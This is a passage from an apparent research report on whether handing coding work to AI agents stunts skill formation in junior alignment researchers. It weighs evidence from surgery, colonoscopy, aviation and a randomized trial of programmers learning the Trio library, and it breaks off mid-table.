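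Feldon and colleagues describe the first result as students being 4.20 times as likely to improve steadily, which overstates it because 4.20 is an odds ratio. Suppose 20 percent of students without active postdocs improve steadily, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 4.2 gives odds of 1.05, or a probability of about 51 percent, so students with active postdocs would be about two and a half times as likely to improve steadily. That is still a large difference, but the interval is wide and the true figure could be much smaller. The fourth-year results are even less certain, because only 7 percent of students made a favorable move that year and 57 percent of the scores were missing.

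The study was observational, so the researchers did not assign students to particular postdocs. Well-run laboratories may attract both talkative postdocs and able students. Students who are learning quickly may start the discussions that postdocs join, or may be more likely to notice those discussions. The sample was too small to test all the predictors together, which makes such explanations harder to rule out. A stronger test would randomly assign postdocs to join discussions in some laboratories but not others, then compare the students' later work.

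Professors may still make a difference that the study missed, because a survey of who joins discussions cannot measure what professors contribute if nearly all of them join. They also hire the postdocs and decide whether the laboratory holds discussions.

### Practice, contact or both

Neither study separates the effect of practice from the effect of contact with skilled people. The physicists who succeeded in Collins's study had talked to someone with a working laser and had also built their own. Everyone he studied was trying to build a laser, so nobody learned to judge one only by watching. His evidence suggests that scientists need contact with skilled people as well as practice, at least in a young field with poor instructions.

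The biology study gives more direct evidence that skill passes through contact between scientists, but its students were in working laboratories and had no AI agent to run their experiments. It therefore cannot show what contact would achieve without bench work. The interviews suggest that contact and bench work often came together. Nearly half of the 82 students interviewed described postdocs as valued mentors or teachers. The help students mentioned most was hands-on instruction in the laboratory (18 interviews), followed by feedback on their work (17).

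If the fellow's training run crashes for the third time, the fellow might ask a more experienced researcher at the next desk for help. That researcher might find the cause and, while scrolling through the code, ask why every answer beginning with "Yes" counts as agreement. If an agent had fixed the crash in a minute, they would not have had that conversation. Some senior staff at Anthropic have already noticed that juniors bring them fewer questions.

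If fellows learn mostly through contact with experienced researchers, a program could make up for what they lose by delegating their coding by having them discuss every delegated experiment with someone experienced, and hand-coding would be optional. If they learn mostly through practice, these discussions would help less. If they learn mainly by talking about work they have done themselves, a fellow who has seen only a chart of the results may have too little to talk about.

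The two failed attempts Collins described, in which people tried to learn from others who had never built a laser, suggest a problem that could take longer to appear in alignment research. Today's alignment mentors mostly learned to write experiments by hand, but a fellow who delegates everything could become a mentor who knows all the details without ever having built an experiment. Two failures in one branch of physics are weak evidence, though, and a fellow who has directed a hundred experiments has more relevant experience than someone who has only collected the plans for a laser.

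The agent might also take the colleague's place, since it has written and run working code and so is closer to the successful laser builders than to the people who had only the plans. Collins doubts that it can replace colleagues altogether. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarizes an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversation within small expert groups, which language models do not currently have access to. It also cites Budding, who argues that these models can acquire tacit knowledge in one philosophical sense. Collins and Thorne's argument concerns judgments about other people's work, so even if they are right, an agent could still teach a fellow a good deal about scoring scripts.

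### What supervisors said in 2026

Academic supervisors now face the same question about the doctorate, which has long been a kind of apprenticeship. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes scientists who try out ideas on an AI system instead of giving them to a student. The AI answers in minutes, while a student might have needed a week or a month, but the student no longer helps turn a vague idea into a research problem. Students can lose this experience even if they never use AI themselves, and professors now have to choose to involve them despite the delay.

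Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), written by a group of geometers, makes contact with other people a central concern. It warns doctoral students not to end up "one-on-one with the AI" and urges regular, detailed discussions with supervisors, laboratory members and other mathematicians. It says students also need technical knowledge to judge the AI's answers.

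Contact with a mentor may become less useful when AI has polished the work they discuss. *In which generative AI interferes with scientific training* (Occam's Typewriter, 2026) describes a laboratory head who used to edit trainees' drafts closely. Manuscripts now arrive in perfect prose, and the laboratory head finds sloppy logic about twice as hard to spot. A mentor reading an agent's tidy report on the flattery experiment could have the same trouble.

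Guangming Daily asked six Chinese scientists whether AI will weaken people's ability to do research (*有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化*, 2026). Ye Tao, who combines data from several sensors, gave the example of a timing error between a camera and a motion sensor. A researcher should ask where the error comes from, how much difference one millisecond makes compared with three, and whether to correct it in hardware or software. Someone who takes an AI's fix may never learn why it works or when it would fail. But Ye accepts AI help with code if people check it, and expects some researchers to become weaker and others to think more deeply than before.

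Luo Tao, who supervises graduate students working on concrete dams, worries more about how they choose problems. Many students now ask a language model for topics, and Luo finds the suggestions mostly rearrange existing work. The valuable questions in Luo's field tend to come from an odd crack or a strange reading at a dam. Miao Dongjing, a measurement scientist, thinks people who habitually accept AI's answers lose their sense of where an error might be before they lose the ability to correct one. If Miao is right, a test that shows people a faulty experiment and asks them to repair it could miss that first loss.

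Chen Xiaole, who searches for useful peptides (short chains of amino acids) in natural materials, disagrees that research ability will decline. Chen cites a Chinese team that used AI to help choose which of thousands of peptides to test, and says such tools free researchers for work that needs scientific judgment. The example shows that AI saves effort, but it does not measure anyone's judgment. Chen also learned the field by separating and identifying peptides the slow way, so this experience is weak evidence about students who start with AI.

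Two others described AI as a way to make unspoken knowledge explicit. Zhang Zhengde, who builds AI systems for large physics facilities, says the work forces scientists to turn their experience into rules and models. One such system, which analyzes neutron measurements, matched human experts on five materials and was about five times as efficient. This is further evidence that some of what experts know could be written down but hadn't been, though students would still have to study the rules in such a system to learn them.

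Chen Xi, who maps the connections between neurons, uses a language model as a partner that questions assumptions. Years earlier, Chen's team had been aligning images of brain slices one after another, and the errors built up. A collaborator asked whether they had considered aligning all the slices at once, and doing so greatly improved the result. Chen now looks for the same kind of challenge from AI. In Chen's example, however, Chen asked the model whether the errors might be systematic instead of random, and the model then listed possible causes, such as slices in the wrong order and differences in staining. The model was extending a doubt Chen already had, not raising a new one as the collaborator did. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, suggests instructing the AI to ask questions and withhold the answer. This would shift more of the collaborator's role to the machine,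 although a student would still have to notice when to give that instruction.

In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), Phillip Isola, who runs an AI laboratory at MIT, tells doctoral students that becoming an expert will still take about as many hours as it used to, perhaps slightly fewer with new AI tools. Alignment training programs are much shorter than a doctorate, so it matters more there whether a fellow spends the time with an experienced colleague or alone with an AI agent.

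## Surgeons, endoscopists and pilots who work beside machines

Newcomers in a laboratory get hands-on practice partly because someone needs their help. A machine can remove that need, or take over the part of a job that kept a person's skills up. Medicine and aviation have more experience with this than research does. Matt Beane watched surgical residents learn beside a robot, doctors in Poland compared endoscopists' detection rates before and after their clinics introduced AI, and researchers at NASA tested airline pilots with some of the cockpit computers switched off. The surgical residents are the closest match to junior alignment researchers because they were still learning, whereas the endoscopists and pilots had mastered their work before machines took over part of it.

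### Surgical residents and the robot

A surgical resident is a qualified doctor who spends several years learning to operate under senior surgeons. Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared how residents learned traditional and robotic surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years observing at five hospitals and then interviewed people at 13 more. He also gathered data on the nurses and technicians in the operating room, according to his account for the American Association for Physician Leadership.

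In open surgery, the surgeon makes a large cut and works inside the body by hand. The job takes more than two hands, so the surgeon needs a resident to hold tissue aside, clear blood and stitch. Residents therefore get practice, and the surgeon gives them harder parts as they improve. Beane found that this way of learning still worked well.

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves instruments inside the patient with hand and foot controls. One person can work all the robot's arms, including one that holds tissue aside, so the surgeon needs little help with the operation. Residents can attach and change instruments at the bedside, but they operate only when the surgeon gives them the controls, and the surgeon can take them back at any moment. *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows* (Beane, 2018) quotes a trainee who said that when this happens, a trainee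 can only sit and think about the mistake, whereas in open surgery "you're still working".

Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents "get ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery. At that rate, a resident who would have worked for two hours in an open operation gets six to twelve minutes at the robot's controls. American surgeons did more than 693,000 robotic operations in 2017, 73 percent more than in 2012.

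A minority of residents became competent anyway, and Beane found that they did three things much more than the others.

- They specialized early, spending time on robotic technique that they were supposed to spend on general training.
- They rehearsed outside the operating room, on simulators and by watching recorded operations, although their profession valued practice on real patients.
- They operated near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision, although hospital policy called for more.

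Beane calls this "shadow learning" because residents did it out of sight and their hospitals tolerated it for its results. But the successful residents became narrow specialists, there were too few of them to meet demand, and the lightly supervised practice put patients at risk.

This is a failure of skill formation, since residents had no skill at robotic surgery to lose. It supports the claim that taking work away from learners takes away learning. It also partly contradicts the claim that nothing can replace what they lose, because some residents replaced it through their own efforts. The official training failed most of the others. Beane's evidence does not show which of the three practices mattered most. Residents chose the practices themselves, and those who spend evenings on a simulator might have found another way to learn. Hospitals have since made some of this practice official.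 CU Anschutz, for example, gives residents practice time at a robot's console.

The robot in these operations did nothing by itself. It let one expert do work that used to take two people, and the expert got all the practice. The nearest parallel in alignment research is therefore a mentor who gives an agent an experiment that would once have gone to a fellow. A fellow who directs the agent is in a better position than the resident, who needed someone else's permission to operate. In the flattery experiment, the fellow could open the scoring script at any time without asking, though a deadline might still keep them from doing so.

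### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the large intestine, then searches the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. They are mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the screen in real time, and the endoscopist decides what to do about them.

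Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used a trial at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system between November 25 and December 14, 2021. After that, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so endoscopists who regularly used AI still did some colonoscopies without it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centers introduced AI with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after that point to give the endoscopists time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

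Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent) when working without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the estimate. Detection fell at all four centers, and only four endoscopists improved. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that they had expected a small effect at most and that the size of the drop suggested "a genuine change in behavior".

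The endoscopists may have missed mostly the less dangerous growths. They still found about 6 advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies, but these numbers are too small to rule out a change.

### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after design compares the same people at two times, so lasting differences between endoscopists cannot explain the result, but anything else that changed between the two periods might. The study had no comparison group of centers that did not introduce AI that winter, so it could not show how much detection would have changed without AI.

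On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the four centers used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that doctors might have found less because they were busier and more tired. He also doubted, in Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months.

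The patients may have changed too. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers hidden differences between patients a major concern. Zhou also notes that the researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

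The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent without AI a few months earlier. Across 20 randomized trials, AI had raised detection by an average of about 8 points. A loss of unaided skill does not obviously explain why aided detection was so low. Heavier workloads or different patients could explain it if they reduced detection on all days. But the drop could be chance, and endoscopists who had begun to rely too much on AI might also have searched less carefully when it was on.

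Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell most at the two centers where it had been highest, by 12.1 points at one and 8.4 at the other. Regression could explain why it fell more at those two than at the rest. Unless the researchers had picked the centers for their high rates, regression is a poor explanation for the overall fall, because detection should have risen at centers where it had been unusually low.

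Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking growths. An endoscopist who has started to wait for the marks will miss more growths without them, but might search as well as before after a week of reminders.

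Other doctors described the change as a shift in effort. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". Once a tool reliably finds growths, endoscopists may give less attention to scanning and more to exposing the whole lining or choosing a treatment. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Three of the study's researchers replied to this and other letters, describing their work as "hypothesis-generating" and asking for better trials.

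### Later colonoscopy studies

One such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), appeared in June 2026. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. In the trial, 13 Norwegian endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least five millimeters. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, there was no significant difference between the two periods without AI in either the more experienced or the less experienced group.

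The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If AI had made the Norwegians less attentive, they may have recovered after stopping. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

The Norwegian result is also consistent with a real decline. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 percent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, detection would have fallen from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large a drop as in Poland.

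A Japanese study came closer to the Polish conditions. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one hospital for three years, during which half the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved. But people can gain skill over three years for many reasons, and those gains might hide a small loss. In *Reply to Henry and East*, a letter of February 2026, the researchers agreed that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow firm conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

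The most relevant evidence on whether AI prevents beginners from learning comes from Kraków, since studies of experienced endoscopists can't show this. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did alone, without AI, those who had trained with AI detected more.

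| Study | Endoscopists | Comparison | Detection rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | Before AI / on AI-free days after its introduction | 28.4% / 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | Before AI / after its removal | 28.3% / 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | Before AI / after its removal | 31.9% / 36.3% |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | Trained without AI / trained with AI | 30.3% / 35.5% |

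The Norwegian rates count growths of at least five millimeters and the others count adenomas, so only the two figures within each row are comparable. The apparent gain among the less experienced Norwegians mostly reflects a change in who did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven, who had low detection rates from the start, did 25 or fewer in the last period. After adjustment, the odds of detection were almost the same before and after AI (ratio 1.03). Pedersen and colleagues also had no group of beginners who learned without AI over the same period, so they could not tell whether AI had sped up or slowed down ordinary learning.

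The Kraków study has the comparison group that the Norwegian study lacked, but only three people in each group. Earlier research found that trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent, so one talented person could produce a five-point gap between the groups, even with 6,000 patients. The result is still evidence against the view that learning with AI always leaves people worse at working without it.

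This may be because the AI in Kraków gave trainees immediate feedback on what they had overlooked. It marked growths while the trainee steered the camera and searched. A comparable coding tool would let the fellow write the scoring script for the flattery experiment and highlight the line that counts every "Yes" as agreement. An agent that writes the script alone gives the fellow no such feedback. Two Israeli gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal about the Polish study worry that even marks on a screen could keep trainees from developing a good search pattern, and they recommend regular sessions with the AI off.

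### Pilots and the ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who monitor automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave an operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that operators' skills decline because they rarely use them. But operators take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual, so they need more skill than before, with less practice. Watching the system is no substitute for practice, because people cannot pay attention to a display for long when almost nothing happens on it.

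Bainbridge was also concerned about beginners. She argued that people develop usable knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching without practice leaves them understanding little. The first automated plants depended on former manual operators, and she warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Today's alignment mentors are in the same position as those operators. Anthropic's "paradox of supervision" is a recent version of the same argument.

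In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, with about three quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer. This computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically. The researchers switched off different systems in turn and scored how well the pilots kept to their assigned course, altitude and speed. A second pilot did what the participant asked but offered no advice.

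In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but they became much worse at remembering procedures, calculating and keeping track of their position.

Pilots also still flew well by hand in the simulator. Only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display off. Yet when the pilots flew the arrival that way, they went off course on 1 of 48 course assignments and missed 5 of 48 altitudes, which was not a statistically significant difference from their results on autopilot. They did worst with the automation partly on. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by the guidance display, but only 2 of 32 without it.

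Navigation was much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate with older radio equipment, which all had learned to use but none still practised with. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use it. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this is "flat-out intellectual work". Three pilots descended below the minimum safe altitude. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they had to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted.

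The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced three. Nearly every pilot noticed a problem, but far fewer identified it and acted on it.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
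| False airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

In a stall, the wings lose lift because the aircraft is flying too slowly or with its nose too high. When the first stall warning came, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, but only 5 added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others.

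These results are relevant to Miao Dongjing's suggestion that the first thing people lose when they rely on AI is the sense of where an error might be. The pilots could still sense that something was wrong but were slow to trace the cause. However, conflicting instruments had given them a reason to be suspicious, and the chart in the flattery experiment gives the fellow no such reason.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, roughly every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time on full autopilot and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow the computer's work closely keep their skills, while those who "set it and forget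 it" lose them. That is plausible, but the correlations are imprecise with only 16 pilots, and the minds of pilots who find navigation difficult may also wander more.

The pilots had probably lost skill, but Casner and colleagues did not observe the loss directly. They had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without computers. They inferred a decline because the pilots reported thorough training followed by little practice. They also warned that their reassuring finding about hand-flying assumes pilots master it first, and may not hold if airlines cut that training. This warning applies to a fellow who has delegated coding to AI since the first week.

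### How research differs

Surgery, colonoscopy and flying differ from alignment research in ways that affect how people learn and whether anyone would notice if they failed to learn.

| | Robotic surgery | Colonoscopy | Airline flying | Alignment experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at issue | Failure of skill formation | Skill loss, if the effect is real | Probable skill loss | Mainly failure of skill formation |
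| Measurable right answer | Partly, in how the patient recovers | Yes for growths found; missed ones stay hidden | Yes, for course, altitude and speed | Only for some questions |
| Feedback | Immediate from the surgeon, slower from the patient | Days for a laboratory result, years for a missed growth | Seconds or minutes | Minutes for a crash, perhaps never for a faulty measure |
| Repetition | Many similar operations | Thousands of similar examinations | Thousands of hours of set procedures | Few experiments, often all different |
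| Cost of a beginner's mistake | Injury to a patient | A cancer that could have been prevented | A crash | Usually wasted time or a wrong conclusion |

Researchers could detect a six-point change in colonoscopy because clinics record the same yes-or-no result for every patient. Even with 1,443 colonoscopies, they could only place the fall between about 2 and 11 points. A fellow might complete a few dozen experiments in a training program, each asking a different question. Nobody could tell from that record whether the fellow's judgment was six points worse than it should be. To detect such a difference, a program would have to give many fellows the same experiments, containing faults known to the organizers.

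Pilots can also check one instrument against another. A 747 has more than one altimeter, and every pilot who followed the faulty one had the correct reading available in the cockpit. A fellow often has to create the second measurement, for instance by reading 50 of the model's answers and scoring them by hand. An agent can sample the answers, but if it also scores them, it may repeat the original mistake.

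The pilots could still fly by hand, probably because they had practised until they no longer had to think about it. The most similar alignment researcher is one who coded for years before handing the work to agents. That person might still write a training script easily but lose track of which data went into which comparison. A fellow in a 12-week program has no time to practise anything that thoroughly, with or without agents, so the pilots' results are of little use for predicting what a fellow would retain.

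Beginners in alignment research have an advantage over surgical residents because their mistakes usually do less harm. Surgeons take back the controls partly to protect the patient, so residents had to practise in ways their hospitals' policies discouraged. A research mentor can let a fellow struggle with a broken experiment for two days with little harm to anyone else. A wrong result can do more harm if other people rely on it, for example to decide whether a model is safe to release.

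Aviation also requires practice because the stakes are high. American pilots who want to fly by instruments must have done so within the last six months, because the early research on forgetting showed how quickly the thinking skills fade. Fellows could adopt a similar rule, such as running one experiment in five by hand, but unlike pilots, they could still work without meeting it.

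## A randomized trial of programmers learning with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned half of 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant and half to learn it without one, then gave everyone a quiz without AI. The surgical residents, endoscopists and pilots, by contrast, were not randomly assigned to work with or without a machine, so other differences between people or periods may explain part of what researchers saw. Shen and Tamkin's trial prompted Goedecke to argue that faster work can make up for learning less from each task.

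### Two tasks in an unfamiliar library

The library was Trio, which Python programmers use for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can start several jobs and switch between them while it waits for slow steps such as downloads. All the participants had more than a year's experience with Python, used it at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio.

After a short warm-up without AI, participants had at most 35 minutes to write two programs: a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone got starter code and a brief introduction to the Trio concepts involved, and could search the web. The 26 people in the AI group also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write complete, correct solutions to both tasks if asked. Shen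 and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat $150. Participants knew a quiz would follow.

The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on seven Trio concepts used in the tasks. Participants answered questions about the concepts, predicted what code would do, and looked for bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because programmers can quickly fix syntax errors with a search or an AI query.

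Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies first. In the first two, about 35 percent and then 25 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, which would have hidden part of any difference between the groups. They switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In the last pilot, many people without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60 percent finished. The main study therefore included hints about that syntax.

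### A gap of about 15 points in 100

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At 0.738, a randomly chosen person who had coded by hand would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70 percent of the time. The reported figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so AI use probably reduced learning here, but by an uncertain amount.

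AI users took about 23 minutes on average and hand coders about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Every AI user finished both tasks, while four hand coders ran out of time on the second. The hand coders scored higher on the quiz even though some had not completed the work it covered.

Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 percent, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4 percent. The 17 probably comes from Anthropic's announcement of the trial, which gives averages of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the hand coders, a difference of 17 percentage points. A chart in the same announcement shows the hand coders at about 65 percent, which fits the 4.15 points better. None of these figures amounts to the 17 percent reduction reported in the headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, since a fall from 65 to 50 percent is a reduction of 23 percent.

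Anthropic's announcement also calls the participants "mostly junior", and InfoQ repeated this. Yet 29 of the 52 (56 percent) had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. In the first version of the table with these figures, the counts add up to 27 AI users and 25 hand coders instead of 26 each. Shen and Tamkin corrected typos in the table a few days later, but the first version's counts and percentages both give 29 participants with at least seven years of coding. Most participants worked as professional or freelance developers. Few were beginners at programming, though some people who have coded for seven years may still be junior at work.

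The trial therefore mainly shows what happens when experienced programmers learn a new tool. Participants who coded by hand scored higher on average at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show whether beginners lose more or less than others.

### Learning from errors

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They suggest that hand coders got better at debugging because they had more errors to fix. In the screen recordings, the median number of errors was three for hand coders and one for AI users. Ten of the twelve people who finished both tasks without errors were AI users.

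Some of these errors were typing mistakes, which teach little. Others required people to understand how Trio works. In Python, calling an asynchronous function only creates an object called a coroutine, which runs when the program "awaits" it. People who forget to write "await" get a warning that the coroutine was never awaited. To get rid of the warning, they have to find out what awaiting does. The quiz tested this knowledge. An AI user whose code worked the first time could finish the task without noticing "await". Both groups had code to read, though, which may be why they differed less on the code-reading questions.

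This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because Shen and Tamkin randomized who got the assistant, not who encountered errors. The hand coders may also have read the instructions more carefully. One AI user admitted getting "lazy" and paying less attention to the introduction and examples than usual. A better test would give everyone the same assistant and have only half of them fix planted errors.

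Errors in Trio also tend to produce a message, but the fault in the flattery experiment's scoring script produces none, so a fellow who wrote the script by hand would get no warning either. The fellow might still notice the problem while deciding how the script should recognize agreement, but that is a different way of learning from the one Shen and Tamkin propose.

### Six ways of using the assistant

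Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort the AI users by how they worked with the assistant. They found six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
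| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation then comprehension | Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

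The 12 people in the last three groups averaged 69 percent, slightly more than the hand coders. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the hand coders and finished a little sooner. If these ways of using AI caused the scores, people could use AI heavily without learning less, as long as they tried to understand what it gave them.

But participants chose how to use the assistant. People who asked about concepts may have been more curious or already known more about asynchronous programming, and might have scored well anyway. People who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost. The groups are also tiny, and the highest score, 86 percent, is the average of two people. Anthropic says that this analysis does not establish cause and effect, so the patterns are best read as hypotheses. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026),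 a study of how people practise with AI, likewise treats the trial's average effect as causal and the contrast between patterns as descriptive.

There are other reasons for caution. The six groups contain only 24 of the 26 AI users. Only four of the AI users mostly wrote their own code, so at least three of the seven in the conceptual group must have copied or pasted some of the assistant's code. People who delegated everything also scored higher than those who repeatedly asked for fixes, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more delegation means less learning. But each of those two groups had only four people, so the difference may be due to chance.

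*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from trials of this kind that the effect depends more on how people and AI divide the thinking than on the technology itself. InfoQ describes a similar finding from a ten-week experiment with 32 students learning React, a tool for building web pages. Students who used AI more to write and debug code got lower grades, but using it for explanations was not significantly associated with lower grades. This is also a correlation, so the lower grades may reflect weaker students needing more help with their code.

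### Objections to the trial

Goedecke's main criticism is about speed. Nine AI users pasted the assistant's code, nine retyped it, four did some of each, and four mostly wrote their own. Goedecke calculates that without the people who spent most of their time retyping, AI users were 25 percent faster than people coding without AI. This is a good reason not to conclude that AI saves no time, and AI users were significantly faster in the last pilot, before Shen and Tamkin added the syntax hints. But 25 percent is not a fair estimate of the time saved, because the calculation leaves out slow people from only the AI group.

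People who retyped the code scored about the same as people who pasted it, so retyping doesn't explain the difference in learning. Typing out a solution apparently teaches little by itself, so a fellow who copied an agent's script line by line would probably not learn much either.

Goedecke also asks why the trial used GPT-4o, which was already an old model. GPT-4o could solve both tasks completely, so a newer model could not have done more of the work. A newer model might have explained Trio better, which would have helped people who asked for explanations. It might also have left AI users with fewer errors to fix, and if the people who coded by hand learned by fixing errors, AI users would then have learned even less.

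Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that the trial cannot show whether the scores predict long-term skill. The gap could close as everyone forgets the details of Trio, or widen if people remember what they worked out themselves better than what an assistant told them.

Participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they were unlikely to need it again and had been told to hurry. One AI user wrote that they spent less time than usual understanding the library because of the time limit. The hand coders had the same limit but no assistant that could write the answer, so hurrying probably reduced their learning less. Fellows have deadlines too, but they usually need their tools again the following week, so they have more reason to learn them.

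Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they tested, and regard their result as a lower bound on how much thinking people hand over to AI. Some AI users spent up to six minutes writing a single question as they reread the instructions and reworded it. This slowed them down but may have taught them something. Agents need fewer and vaguer instructions, so their users can skip this step.

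That reasoning is sensible but goes beyond the data. The four participants who delegated everything worked most like agent users, and their score of 39 percent was low but not the lowest. Agents also free up time that users could spend reading the code or checking the results. Doing so would affect how much they learn, but the trial provides no evidence on whether they do.

### Does faster work make up the difference?

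The break-even rule for delegated experiments also applies to this trial. The table uses 25 minutes and 65 percent as the hand coders' average time and score. A group breaks even if its score divided by its time is at least as high as the hand coders'.

| Group | Time relative to hand coders | Score relative to hand coders | Keeps pace? |
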